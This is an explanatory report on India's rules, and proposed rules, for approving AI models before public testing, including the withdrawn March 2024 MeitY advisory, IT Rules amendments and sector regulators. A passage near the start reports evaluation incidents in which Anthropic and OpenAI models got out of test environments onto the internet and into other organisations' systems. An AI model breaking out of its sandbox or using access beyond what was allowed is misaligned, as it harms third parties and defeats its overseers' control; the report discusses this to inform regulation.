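# Government approval before AI models are tested with the public: India's rules, its AI safety bodies and how other countries compare

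## What can a government require before an AI model is tested with the public?

Developers often test artificial intelligence (AI) models with the public before the models are finished. A government can require as little as a published safety report or as much as official permission before public testing begins. As of early December 2026, India has no general requirement for such permission. According to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*, the country has no single AI law, and the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act) and its rules govern most AI services.

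That may change. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the lead ministry for AI, is preparing a law. Officials told the broadcaster NDTV that the options for particularly capable models include "a vetting process before it rolls out". A consultation paper will come first, and the ministry's secretary, S Krishnan, said on 25 November 2026 that it was "in the final stages", according to Asianet Newsable's *MeitY Secretary Confirms Government AI Regulation Papers Coming Soon*.

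The debate is mostly about frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. Indian law does not define the term yet, and the definition will determine who has to comply. NDTV describes two possible definitions. One is a threshold of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure and lets a developer know in advance whether a model will exceed it, but computing power alone does not capture every risk. The other is an assessment of what the model can do, which tracks the danger better but requires somebody to test the model to find out whether the testing rule applies to it. The government is also wary of a broad definition, which could burden startups and researchers whose models pose much less risk.

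### Where testing ends and release begins

A government can step in at four stages. The earliest is internal testing, when only the developer's staff use the model. Incidents in 2026 suggest that this stage already carries real risks. NDTV reports that Claude models from the US developer Anthropic got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, because the test environments mistakenly allowed internet access. Models from OpenAI, in an internal evaluation, exploited a vulnerability to get online and reached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because both incidents happened during tests, a rule that applied only from a model's first public use would not have covered them.

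The next stage is closed testing, in which the developer gives outside evaluators access to the unreleased model. The evaluators may be a research group, a contractor or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. They have less reason than the developer to judge the model favourably, but they can examine only what the developer lets them see. Pre-release evaluation means testing a model's capabilities and safeguards before the developer offers it to users, whether the developer or an outsider runs the tests.

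The next stage is a limited public preview, often called a "beta". This is public testing in the strict sense, because members of the public use the model while the developer is still assessing its behaviour. The last stage, general release, opens the model to anyone who accepts the terms.

In practice, a preview becomes a release gradually. For example, an imaginary company has a new chatbot that answers questions in Hindi and English. Its staff use it in January, and outside experts try to make it fail in February. In March the company lets in 50,000 people from a waiting list, under a banner that reads "beta: answers may be wrong". It reads the complaints and changes the model every week. In May it drops the waiting list. By August two million people use the chatbot, still under the banner, which the company removes in October.

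The company's lawyers could argue that it released the model in October, though a user who acted on bad medical advice in March would find that strange. If the law's duties begin at "release", the company has a reason to leave the beta banner up indefinitely. If they begin when any outsider uses the model, they also cover a university group that tests a small model on forty students. Because the model changes weekly, an authority that approved the March version would not have examined the August one. A workable rule would probably have to ignore the word "beta" and rely on things an official can check, such as the number of people with access and how far the model has changed since its last tests. MeitY's short-lived permission rule of March 2024 did not settle these questions. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that there was no uniform definition even of "untested".

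### Seven requirements, from the mildest to the strictest

The requirements a government can impose differ in who decides whether the model is released, what evidence they use, and what happens if the authority never answers. The rule for unanswered applications often determines who bears the burden of a slow or understaffed office. The usual designs are described below, though a legislature can vary any of the details.

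| Requirement | Who decides | On what evidence | If the authority stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The developer | Its own tests, by its own standards | Nothing changes, since the authority has no part in the decision |
| Published safety documents | The developer, with outsiders able to criticise | Whatever the developer discloses | Release goes ahead |
| Notification or registration | The developer, once it has filed | Basic facts about the company and the model | Release goes ahead, at once or after a fixed wait |
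| Mandatory testing without a veto | The developer, once the tests are complete | Results of tests that the law or a regulator specifies | Release goes ahead, even after poor results |
| Supervised sandbox | The authority, which admits the product and sets limits | The product's behaviour during the trial | The company cannot enter; once inside, it stays under the limits until they expire |
| Prior approval with a veto | The authority | The developer's file, the authority's own tests, or both | The company waits, unless the law treats silence as consent after a deadline |
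| Suspension after release | The authority | Incidents, complaints or new test results | The model stays available |

India's general policy so far falls in the top two rows. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee that MeitY set up in July 2025, asked companies to adopt voluntary frameworks and publish transparency reports, and asked regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes". As the industry matures, some baseline measures may become mandatory, with each sector's regulators enforcing them. Relying on promises and self-published reports is a problem because the party with the most to gain from a launch also chooses the tests, although a published report at least gives outsiders something to check.

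The government has sometimes described this policy in stricter terms. In December 2025 its press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), stated that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". This does not imply an approval step, because in the same statement the Bureau described the Guidelines as principle-based, not prescriptive, and left enforcement to sectoral regulators within their legal mandates.

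On 30 October 2026 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines on AI in telecom networks and services that would require both notification and testing. *Accountability By Design* (2026), a note by the law firm Khaitan & Co, explains that a telecom company would have to file its internal AI policy with TRAI within seven working days of the policy taking effect. Because the policy would already be in force, the company would be notifying TRAI rather than asking for permission. It would also have to carry out validation, conformity and impact assessments when it deploys or modifies an AI system. Companies would keep a record of AI incidents, including those during testing, and report the serious ones to TRAI. The draft is not yet binding. TRAI extended the deadline for comments to 4 December, according to TelecomTalk's *TRAI Proposes That Telcos Track Customer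 Reports of AI Harm* (2026).

A testing requirement can deter companies from launching dangerous models even if the government can't block a launch. Suppose the imaginary chatbot turns out to be good at finding security holes in banking software, and the company launches it anyway. The launch is lawful, but the test result is on file, and a court or regulator can use it against the company if harm follows. How much this deters companies depends on who is liable for what an AI model does, which India has not settled.

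People use "sandbox" to mean two different things. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company tries a product under agreed limits, sometimes with relief from ordinary rules. The Guidelines committee meant this kind when it wrote of experimentation "in real-world environments without the risk of immediate non-compliance", a passage quoted in EY's *AI governance guidelines*. Engineers use the word for an isolated computing environment that a model is not supposed to be able to leave. When officials told NDTV that developers might have to test very capable models in a sandbox before wider deployment, they seem to have meant something closer to the engineers' version, since the aim was to observe the model and find vulnerabilities before release. Compulsory testing of that kind adds to a company's burden, whereas a regulatory sandbox reduces it.

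Prior approval is a rule that a company may not offer a model until a public authority has approved it. The IT Act already requires this kind of approval for companies that issue electronic signature certificates, which need a licence. Sections 21 to 26 of *The Information Technology Act, 2000* cover the application, renewal, grant or rejection, and suspension of that licence. An official called the Controller runs the system. Disobeying the Controller's directions can bring up to two years in prison or a fine of 100,000 rupees, according to the digest in Nyaykosh's *The Information Technology Act, 2000*. Licensing a digital service is therefore possible in principle under Indian law. A similar rule for AI models would need the same parts (an application, a named decision-maker and a procedure for refusal), as well as a standard of "safe enough" for a product that can do thousands of different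 things.

Suspending a model after release is in one respect the harshest measure, because it takes away something people already use. It can also be combined with any of the others. NDTV reports that the United States restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026 on national security grounds, then lifted the restrictions, and that access began to return in July. India's electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has said that there must be "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control". Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* notes that he did not say who would have that power. Suspension can work for a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers, but the company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

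If a company needs prior approval to test a model with the public, an overworked office delays the company, but if the office can only suspend tests, the public is exposed to any risks from the model until the office acts.

### What gives a requirement force in Indian law

Whether a ministry has the power to impose any of these requirements depends largely on the kind of document it uses.

An Act of Parliament can create new duties, offences and regulators. The government makes rules under powers granted by an Act, such as section 87 of the IT Act. Rules also bind companies, but they cannot go beyond the parent Act. For example, MeitY amended the Information Technology Rules, 2021 in February 2026 to add duties concerning deepfakes and other synthetic content, as Mint's *AI governance* (2026) notes.

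An advisory, which is a ministry's written statement of what it expects from companies, is weaker. IAPP says advisories "do not constitute binding rules under Indian law". Lawyers writing on the legal site Mondaq agree, citing many court judgments, and doubt whether MeitY had the power under its own Rules to issue an advisory on AI governance at all. Companies still have reason to worry, because the ministry warned of penal consequences under the IT Act in its March 2024 advisory. Government departments use office memorandums to communicate and record decisions. An office memorandum can set up a committee or instruct officials, but by itself it places no duty on a private company.

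The officials preparing the new law appear to accept these limits. They told NDTV that the United States had no statute on the subject and so relied on executive powers, and that "the Indian system does not allow that". This is the view of unnamed officials promoting a bill, not a court ruling. If they are right, a binding approval rule for frontier models requires an Act.

Most of the pressure that MeitY can put on online services today comes instead from a protection that a company can lose. Section 79 of the IT Act gives intermediaries safe harbour, which means they are not liable for third parties' information. The *Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008* defines an intermediary as anyone who "on behalf of another person receives, stores or transmits" an electronic record, or provides a service with respect to it. Its examples include telecom providers, search engines and cyber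 cafes. UNODC's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases* (2000), a copy of Section 79 in a United Nations database of laws, sets out the conditions for protection. The intermediary must either only provide access to a communication system, or avoid starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, or selecting or modifying its contents. In both cases it must observe due diligence and follow the central government's prescribed guidelines. It loses the protection if it helps in an unlawful act, or if it fails to remove unlawful material quickly after learning of it or being notified by the government.

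A company without safe harbour may still operate, but it cannot use section 79 as a defence if someone sues or prosecutes it over the content.

It is unclear whether companies that develop chatbots are intermediaries. A chatbot composes its answers, whereas a search engine points to pages that other people wrote, so it is hard to describe a chatbot as passing on somebody else's information. Khaitan & Co (2025) questions whether the definition covers AI systems. But an official quoted in Business Standard's *Rethink on safe harbour rules for AI models and tools* said the "general understanding" is that all these companies are internet intermediaries, though the official thought it unfair for them to disclaim responsibility for what their tools generate. A developer outside the definition does not have to carry out the due diligence that the rules require of intermediaries, but it also has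 no safe harbour.

The Guidelines committee preferred to have each industry's existing regulator govern the uses of AI, and to leave the underlying technology alone. The regulator for the imaginary chatbot would therefore depend on the customer. If a bank puts it on its website, the Reserve Bank of India has an interest, and in June 2026 it released draft guidelines on managing the risks of models. If a telecom company uses it to handle complaints, TRAI's draft would apply. If the developer offers it directly to the public as a general assistant, which is how most frontier models reach people, it belongs to no particular industry, and MeitY has to rely on the IT Act. The committee acknowledged this gap in the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which mention "the absence of a nodal regulator for emerging technologies".

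## What happened when India asked companies to seek permission in March 2024?

In March 2024 MeitY tried to fill part of this gap with a two-page letter telling online companies to get the government's explicit permission before letting people in India use AI models that were still under test or unreliable. It dropped the requirement two weeks later.

### From deepfakes to a question about the prime minister

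The letter followed months of pressure on platforms over deepfakes, AI-generated likenesses of real people. In November 2023, MeitY asked the largest social media companies to take down deepfakes within 24 hours of a complaint, according to *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024). On 26 December 2023 it sent another advisory, this time to all intermediaries. The advisory followed a month of discussions between the companies and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and IT, according to the press release reprinted in CRN India's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules*.

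The December advisory mostly restated duties under the Information Technology Rules, 2021 (the IT Rules). Companies had to tell users clearly what content Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits and let them report violations in the app. In February 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, that it had warned intermediaries they would lose safe harbour if they did not comply.

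Late that month a journalist asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Chandrasekhar called the answer a direct violation of the IT Rules and of criminal law. According to datenschutz notizen's *A Tale of Two Advisories*, he also posted that companies could not use their AI's unreliability as an excuse. Google apologised for what Computer Weekly's *Indian government issues advisory to mitigate AI risks* calls Gemini's "unsubstantiated comments" about Modi. The exchange probably explains why the ministry used the word "unreliable" in its next advisory a few days later.

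### The letter of 1 March and the ministers' explanations

MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) said the new demands were needed because intermediaries and platforms were failing to carry out their due diligence under the IT Rules. Its third demand was that companies get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before making "under-testing / unreliable" AI available to users on the "Indian Internet". They also had to label the model's output as possibly wrong. MeitY asked companies to comply immediately and submit a status report within 15 days.

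The letter was addressed to all intermediaries and platforms, but the startup news site Inc42 lists only eight recipients: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube (for Gemini), Twitter, Snap, Microsoft/LinkedIn (for OpenAI) and ShareChat. The Indian AI developers Sarvam AI and Krutrim did not get it. Other companies could not easily look it up either. On 12 March, lawyers said in DataGuidance's *India* (2024) that the advisory was still not on the ministry's website.

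Startup founders objected to the request at once. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Pratik Desai, whose company Kissan AI offers AI-based help to farmers, found it demotivating. Sinha quotes the complaint that only "giant corporations" could afford the extra testing and the approval process.

On Monday 4 March both ministers tried to calm the reaction. Chandrasekhar posted on X that the advisory applied to large platforms and not to startups. He called seeking permission and labelling a model an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue, according to Scroll.in's *Only ‘large platforms’ need Centre’s permission to deploy certain AI products*. Rediff's *AI Model Testing* reports that Vaishnaw, the senior minister, said the advisory was not binding but insisted that no untested AI model could be made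 public. *India advises pre-approval for new AI deployments by tech firms* reports that he also limited the request to AI on social media and excluded agriculture and healthcare. Those limits would have exempted Desai's company.

These explanations gave companies three accounts of who needed permission: every intermediary and platform, only large platforms, or only social media companies. The ministers' remarks could not settle which was correct, because a post on X does not amend an official document. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, treats the posts as a guide to the government's intentions with no statutory effect.

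The ministers may have had in mind the IT Rules' category of "significant social media intermediary", a service that mainly connects users with one another and has at least five million registered users in India. If MeitY meant only those services, its permission rule left a large gap. A developer that offers a chatbot on its own website does not mainly connect users with one another, so it could have released a highly capable model without asking permission.

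### What changed on 15 March

MeitY replaced the letter on 15 March. The table compares the two texts, using MeitY's original wording for the first and accounts by lawyers and the press for the second.

| Clause | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission for under-tested or unreliable AI | Required | Dropped |
| Label warning that output may be wrong | Required in addition to permission | Kept, and extended to further development of such models |
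| Consent pop-up | A suggested way to warn users | Kept as a suggestion, with equivalent mechanisms allowed |
| Unlawful content | Companies must not let users create or share it with AI, under Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act | Kept, and widened to other laws in force |
| Bias and elections | Systems must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the electoral process | Kept |
| Terms of service | Must tell users what happens if they deal in unlawful information | Kept |
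| Metadata on possible deepfakes | A permanent label or identifier that traces the content to its source | Kept, and extended to users who later alter the content |
| Status report to MeitY | Due within 15 days | Dropped |
| Start date | Immediate | Immediate |
| Warning of prosecution | Under the IT Act and other criminal statutes | Kept |

The revised advisory dropped two clauses and kept the rest, some in a broader form. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) describes the extension to all other laws as "expansive to say the least". IAPP thought the revision also expanded the consequences of non-compliance, but this seems to be a misreading, because MeitY had already threatened prosecution under several criminal statutes on 1 March.

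The first advisory's metadata clause allowed for identifying the "first originator" of a deepfake, but accounts conflict on whether the revised version kept this phrase. MyInd's *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* (2024) reports that the revision removed it, while Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* lists it among the duties. The difference matters to messaging companies because WhatsApp and others have had technical difficulty tracing who first sent a message.

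The biggest change was that companies no longer needed the government's agreement before releasing an under-tested model. Under the second text, a company decided for itself whether its model was under-tested and, if so, attached a warning. Many chatbots already carried one. The legal blog IPRMENTLAW pointed to the line below ChatGPT's text box about possible mistakes, and wondered whether that would count as an "equivalent mechanism" or whether users had to see a pop-up. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) found the pop-up confusing, because a consent pop-up normally asks users to agree, but this one only had to inform them.

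Neither text required companies to test anything. Vaishnaw described the policy as "test it properly and implement it only after testing", as quoted in Lokmat Times' *Ministry brought advisory on AI in interest of citizens' safety*. But the 1 March text allowed a company to release an untested model if it had permission and a label, and the 15 March text required only the label. A company could use the same warning whether it had spent six months or an afternoon looking for dangerous behaviour.

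### Why the permission rule could not work as written

MeitY did not define "under-testing" or "unreliable". Tripathy notes that India had no testing standard for AI, no certification and no recognised laboratories, so a company had no way to show that its model had been tested enough. "Unreliable" was a bigger problem because all chatbots make factual mistakes. As IPRMENTLAW observed of the labelling clause that survived, no AI platform could guarantee that its technology was fully reliable. Read literally, the permission rule therefore covered every chatbot in India, and arguably much ordinary software, since it also named "software(s) or algorithm(s)".

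The imaginary Hindi and English chatbot is plainly under test while the beta banner is up. Once the company removes the banner, the testing may be over, but the chatbot still gets some answers wrong, so it is unreliable in the everyday sense. The company could not have worked out from the letter whether it ever stopped needing permission.

A company that decided to apply would not have known how, because the letter contained no application form, no list of the evidence to submit and no criteria for approval. It named no decision-maker beyond the "Government of India", although an official of the ministry's cyber law group signed it and gave a phone number and an email address. The government set itself no deadline, and because permission had to be explicit, a company that got no reply would have had to keep waiting. The letter provided no way to appeal a refusal. By contrast, the IT Act's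 licences for electronic signature certificates come with a set procedure.

The clause also applied to products already on the market, because it covered the "use" and "availability" of AI, and companies had to comply "with immediate effect". On a literal reading, Google would have had to take Gemini offline in India on 1 March and wait for approval under a system that did not exist.

### Whether MeitY had the legal power

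MeitY cited no provision that allowed it to demand permission. The best case for its authority starts from the IT Rules. Tripathy points out that the government made Rule 3, on due diligence, under section 87 of the IT Act, which lets it issue guidelines to intermediaries. An advisory that explains Rule 3 can then have indirect force. It may not be binding, but a company that ignores it may also be breaking the Rule, and that could cost the company its safe harbour. (Draft rules from 2026 would go further and tie safe harbour to compliance with advisories.)

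This argument works fairly well for the clauses on unlawful content and terms of service, which closely follow Rule 3, but not for the permission clause. Rule 3(1)(b) lists prohibited content, such as obscene material, impersonation and content that infringes copyright, and does not address whether a product may be offered at all. Tripathy concludes that the permission clause was arguably an overreach, because it created a licensing system that MeitY had no power under the IT Act to introduce. ThePrint's *AI governance a delicate dance between innovation & oversight* likewise argues that the advisory went well beyond the IT Rules.

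MeitY could have amended the IT Rules instead. AZB & Partners note that, before the advisory, the ministry had indicated that it might add due diligence duties for AI models to Rule 3(1)(b). An amendment would have had more force than the advisory, within the limits of the IT Act. But the IT Rules were also being challenged, and Sinha counted 17 petitions before Indian courts against their constitutional validity in March 2024.

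Chandrasekhar had described permission as insurance for companies. Sinha asked what law let the government shield companies from existing liabilities if the advisory only restated them. If permission did protect companies from lawsuits, it was odd to deny that protection to startups, which can least afford to be sued. Section 79 does not support the minister's claim, because its conditions for safe harbour do not include government approval of a product.

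### Whether anyone applied

There is no public record of any company applying for permission under the advisory, or of the government refusing one. This is weak evidence that no company applied, because the advisory did not provide for a public register and a company would have had little reason to announce an application. But the timing makes applications unlikely, since Vaishnaw called the advisory non-binding on its third day and MeitY withdrew the rule on 15 March, one day before the status reports were due.

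The episode is good evidence that an approval rule fails without definitions, a procedure and a legal basis. But as far as anyone knows, officials never examined any models, so the episode does not show how long a properly designed approval system would delay launches in India or whether officials would catch a dangerous model.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The government's main concern was the general election due to begin in April. Vaishnaw said the advisory was necessary for the safety of citizens and of the democratic process. This argument had some merit, because a false claim about a candidate can reach millions of people in the last days of a campaign, and a court case afterwards cannot change how they voted. The government could also point to a specific failure, since Google had apologised for Gemini's comments.

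Even so, a permission rule was poorly suited to that concern. A chatbot can produce endless different answers, so an official who approved Gemini in March could not have checked what it would write about a candidate in May. The clause on bias and elections addressed the problem more directly, but it also had weaknesses. Tripathy gives the example of Indian languages with gendered nouns, where a model may produce a gendered answer when the user expected a neutral one, and a bias check designed for English would not work in the same way.

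The permission rule also carried a political risk. The dispute began with a chatbot's answer about the prime minister, and the rule would have let his government decide which chatbots could operate during an election. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, argued that the rule enabled the government to "strategically exert control" over AI. It pointed to Krutrim, a newly launched Indian chatbot that also gave inaccurate and invented answers but drew much less attention than Gemini. The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that the government was favouring Indian companies. The eight recipients included ShareChat, which is Indian, so MeitY may simply have written to the largest social media services.

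Critics in the technology industry were more worried about a return of the "licence raj", the permit system that restricted Indian businesses for decades until the reforms of 1991. Chandrasekhar's exemption for startups partly addressed this objection, but he never defined a startup, and AZB & Partners noted that some startups have very large numbers of users. A founder whose chatbot suddenly became popular could not have known when the exemption would stop applying.

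Opinions also differ on what the quick reversal shows about the government. Nachiappan, in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, takes it as a sign of agility. Sinha, writing before the withdrawal, compared the advisory to the government's 2015 draft encryption policy, which it withdrew within a month, blaming a junior officer for the drafting. MeitY deserves some credit for correcting its mistake in 14 days, but the companies' objections were obvious, and the ministry could have heard them by publishing a draft first.

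Nachiappan expected the revised advisory to encourage OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft to bring their untested models to India, and saw this as a way to speed up adoption. Eleven days before the revision, Vaishnaw had said no untested model could be made public.

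## Does a company need approval today to test a frontier model in India?

As of early December 2026, a company does not need any authority's approval to offer a frontier model, finished or unfinished, to the Indian public. The main exception is medicine, where a company may need permission to test diagnostic or treatment software on patients. Outside medicine, Indian law applies to the model's output, the personal data that testers type into it, and the regulated firms that adopt it. Most of these legal duties begin only once people are using the model.

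The government can still block a model after release. Section 69A of the IT Act lets it block public access to online information on grounds such as national security and public order, and in 2020 the government used it to block TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. Such orders have their own procedure and confidentiality requirements (Hindustan Times, *Tell users about takedown notices*). But the government needs one of the section's grounds, so it could not block a chatbot merely because the developer had tested it badly.

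MeitY has also intervened before a launch. In July 2026 it directed WhatsApp to halt a planned username feature until consultations were complete, because it was worried about impersonation, phishing and fraud. According to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*, the government is now exploring a requirement for social media and messaging platforms to inform the authorities before making major product changes that affect user safety. A username feature is very different from a frontier model, but the ministry could also contact a company before it launches a model.

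### Duties on realistic images, audio and video

The newest binding rules on AI output are the amendments to the IT Rules that MeitY notified on 10 February 2026. They took effect ten days later, a timeline that Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026) calls "aggressive". They cover "synthetically generated information", which AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) describes as computer-generated or computer-altered audio, visual or audio-visual material that appears authentic and shows a person or event in a way viewers are likely to take for real.

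This definition does not cover text. The amendment's labelling duties therefore apply when a model generates a convincing photograph of a minister taking a bribe, but not when it writes working malware or gives dangerous medical advice. This leaves out much of what worries governments about frontier models, such as their ability to find security holes, which they do in text and code.

An intermediary that offers a tool for making synthetic content must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from creating or sharing unlawful material. It must also label lawful synthetic material prominently, with metadata or another identifier that shows which tool produced it. The amendment does not require any test before launch, but a company can hardly know whether its filters work unless it tries to get past them, so the duty to stop unlawful material gives it a reason to test.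 It does not have to show anyone the results before launch.

Large social media platforms must also ask users to declare whether the content they upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label synthetic content before publishing it. If someone taking part in a preview makes a fake video and posts it on Instagram, these duties apply to Instagram.

The amendment also shortened the deadlines for removing content. Intermediaries now have three hours to act on a court or government direction, down from 36, and two hours for certain sensitive material, including deepfakes and intimate images shared without consent. They must inform users about the rules at least once every three months, according to SCC Online (2026).

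The deadlines may be the hardest part for a small foreign developer. An order sent from Delhi at 2 p.m. in winter reaches San Francisco at 12.30 a.m., so the company needs someone on call through the night. It is also unclear what removal achieves against a generator, because deleting one video does not stop the model from making a near-identical one for the next user.

Compliance so far has been patchy. The ministry thought that social media platforms were labelling AI content poorly, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*. The article also mentions a letter MeitY sent to X on 2 January 2026, before the amendment, about serious failures to prevent the chatbot Grok from generating obscene and sexually explicit content. Grok was already available to the public by then, so the ministry was responding to harm that had already occurred.

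X is plainly an intermediary, because it carries its users' posts, but the status of a company that only runs a chatbot on its own website is still unsettled. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that the answer depends on the nature of the service and its functions, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). This leaves each company to assess its own status. The February amendment somewhat supports the view that generators are intermediaries, since it addresses intermediaries that provide tools for creating synthetic content. But that description also fits a social network with a built-in image generator, so the wording does not settle whether a standalone chatbot is an intermediary.

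### Duties on testers' personal data

Public testing produces a lot of personal data because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Developers want to read those conversations to find where the model fails. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 will regulate how companies handle this data, but most of it does not apply yet.

The government notified the Act's rules in November 2025 and brought the law into force in stages. The provisions setting up the Data Protection Board, which will enforce the Act, took effect immediately. Registration of consent managers, which are services that help people give and withdraw consent, followed a year later. The main duties are due to start in May 2027, eighteen months after notification. A company that opened a six-month preview in December 2026 would become subject to those duties before the preview ended.

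From May 2027, the developer will need a lawful basis, usually consent, to process what testers type. It will have to give testers a notice explaining what data it collects and why, protect the data, report breaches to the Board and to the people affected, and let testers withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. If testers consented before that date, the developer will have to send them a notice as soon as reasonably practicable. Testers under 18 will need a parent's verifiable consent. Failure to take reasonable security measures can bring a penalty of up to 2.5 billion rupees. The Act also covers data processed abroad in connection with offering goods or services to people in India.

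Until then, companies are mostly subject to the older section 43A of the IT Act and the government's 2011 rules under it. These let people claim compensation if a company negligently handles sensitive data such as passwords, financial details and medical records. They cover ordinary conversations much less.

India's data protection law does not require anyone to approve a model or test it for dangerous capabilities. But it could change how a company runs a preview. Testers who withdraw consent can ask the developer to erase their data, and it is difficult to remove what a model has already learned from a conversation.

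The IT Rules also require a company that counts as an intermediary to keep users' registration details for 180 days after they close their accounts. JSA's *Evolving safe harbour framework for intermediaries under the proposed amendments* (2026) describes an unresolved tension between this requirement and the data protection law, and advises intermediaries to prepare a defensible way of refusing erasure requests. A preview's sign-up page that promises to delete everything on request would therefore promise too much.

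### How a future advisory could make permission compulsory

The March 2024 permission request failed partly because advisories do not bind companies. On 30 March 2026, MeitY proposed draft amendments to the IT Rules, known as the Second Amendment Rules, that would make advisories binding on intermediaries. The ministry called the changes "clarificatory and procedural", but they are more substantial than that description suggests.

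MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026) proposes a new Rule 3(4), which would require an intermediary to "comply with and give effect to" any advisory, clarification, direction, code of practice or similar document that the ministry issues about the due diligence requirements in the IT Rules. Compliance would become part of the due diligence on which safe harbour depends, so a company that ignored an advisory could lose that protection.

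The draft would also require each advisory to be in writing, name its legal basis, specify which intermediaries it covers and what they must do, and be consistent with the IT Act and the Rules. The March 2024 permission letter would have failed these conditions because it cited no legal basis for requiring permission and did not make clear whom it covered.

A better-drafted letter might pass some of them. If Rule 3(4) is in force and MeitY wants to approve new video generators before the public can use them, it could issue an advisory on the existing duty to take reasonable technical measures against unlawful synthetic content, stating that an intermediary meets this duty only if the ministry has reviewed its safeguards. It could limit the advisory to generators with more than, say, 50,000 Indian users. The advisory would have a named legal basis and a clear scope, and a company that launched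 without the review would risk its safe harbour.

The company could still argue that the ministry was creating a new licence requirement while claiming only to explain a safeguard. JSA notes that a direction that goes too far could be challenged under Article 226 of the Constitution, which lets people ask a High Court to review government action. Dhruv Garg, a partner at the Indian Governance and Policy Project, told Hindustan Times that executive action cannot create entirely new liabilities. On this view, MeitY cannot use an advisory to give itself a licensing power that Parliament never granted.

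Courts hold the government to its own procedures. On 5 October 2026, the Punjab and Haryana High Court quashed a notice because the officer who issued it was too junior under the rules. The notice had led Meta to block a news company's Facebook page in India. But a legal challenge takes time, so a company that wants to launch next month might find it easier to submit to the review.

The argument would be much weaker for text because the February amendment's safeguards do not cover it. MeitY would have to rely on the IT Rules' general list of content users may not share. A developer that does not meet the definition of an intermediary could also ignore the advisory. Rule 3(4) would therefore give MeitY the most influence over social media companies with AI features, and the least over developers of the standalone text and coding models that dominate the debate about frontier AI.

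The draft has not become law, as far as public reports show. MeitY revised it on 21 April 2026 to require labels on synthetic content to stay visible throughout a video, and extended the deadline for comments to 7 May, according to ThePrint. In August an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might notify Rule 3(4) separately, because talks with the information and broadcasting ministry were delaying other parts of the package. MeitY also planned a schedule listing which advisories would be binding. Industry bodies representing large social media companies want the rule withdrawn. Reports on MeitY's 30 November advisory, which told platforms to notify users about takedowns, still described it as a request.

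Two other developments could weaken the rule even if MeitY adopts it. In an order of 15 October, the Supreme Court said that losing safe harbour was too drastic a penalty for routine non-compliance and too weak a deterrent against persistent violations, and it called for proportionate penalties such as fines. Officials are also considering whether to remove safe harbour from social media companies and keep it for services that only carry information. Barik reports in *Government looks at scrapping legal immunity for social media platforms* that this idea is exploratory and would probably need an amendment by Parliament. If Parliament agreed, MeitY could no longer threaten those companies with the loss of safe harbour.

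### What the sector regulators require

More specific rules apply when a regulated business uses a frontier model. The table lists the main documents. It gives the status of the securities, banking and court documents as of 1 July 2026, when AZB & Partners last updated its list of them.

| Sector | Document | Status | Steps before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | SEBI's amended regulations, February 2025 | Binding | No approval of the AI tool |
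| Securities | SEBI's consultation paper, June 2025 | Proposal | Testing away from live systems |
| Banking | RBI's FREE-AI report, August 2025 | Guidance | No binding step |
| Telecoms | TRAI's draft guidelines, October 2026 | Draft | Validation, conformity and impact assessments |
| Courts | Supreme Court's draft regulations, June 2026 | Draft | Impact assessments and testing in a controlled environment |
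| Medicine | Medical Devices Rules, 2017 | Binding | Permission for certain clinical investigations |

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the stock market, has the clearest binding rule on liability. Its 2025 regulations make stock exchanges, brokers and other regulated firms responsible for any AI they use, whether they built it or bought it, and however little they use it. The firms must protect investors' data and are liable for the consequences of relying on the AI's output. A broker doesn't need SEBI's consent to start using a frontier model, but it can't avoid liability for the model's bad advice by blaming the developer.

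SEBI's consultation paper proposes that firms test their AI before launch in an environment separate from the live one, so that faults in a trading model, for example, could be found before it handles real money. Such testing is useful for a model with a narrow job but less informative about a general-purpose agent, which may behave differently with real websites and real people. The paper also proposes that firms tell clients about an AI product's risks and limitations. In May 2026, SEBI's chairman promised guidelines on AI-driven trading.

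The RBI's report, *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence*, makes 26 recommendations to the financial sector on topics such as governance, consumer protection and assurance. The recommendations indicate what the regulator is likely to expect of banks, but a bank can depart from them without breaking the law.

TRAI's draft would reach further down the supply chain than most Indian documents. Hindustan Times reports that it would make telecom companies directly responsible for failures of AI they buy from vendors. A telecom company would then probably demand test results from the developer before signing a contract, even though the developer would have no obligation to TRAI.

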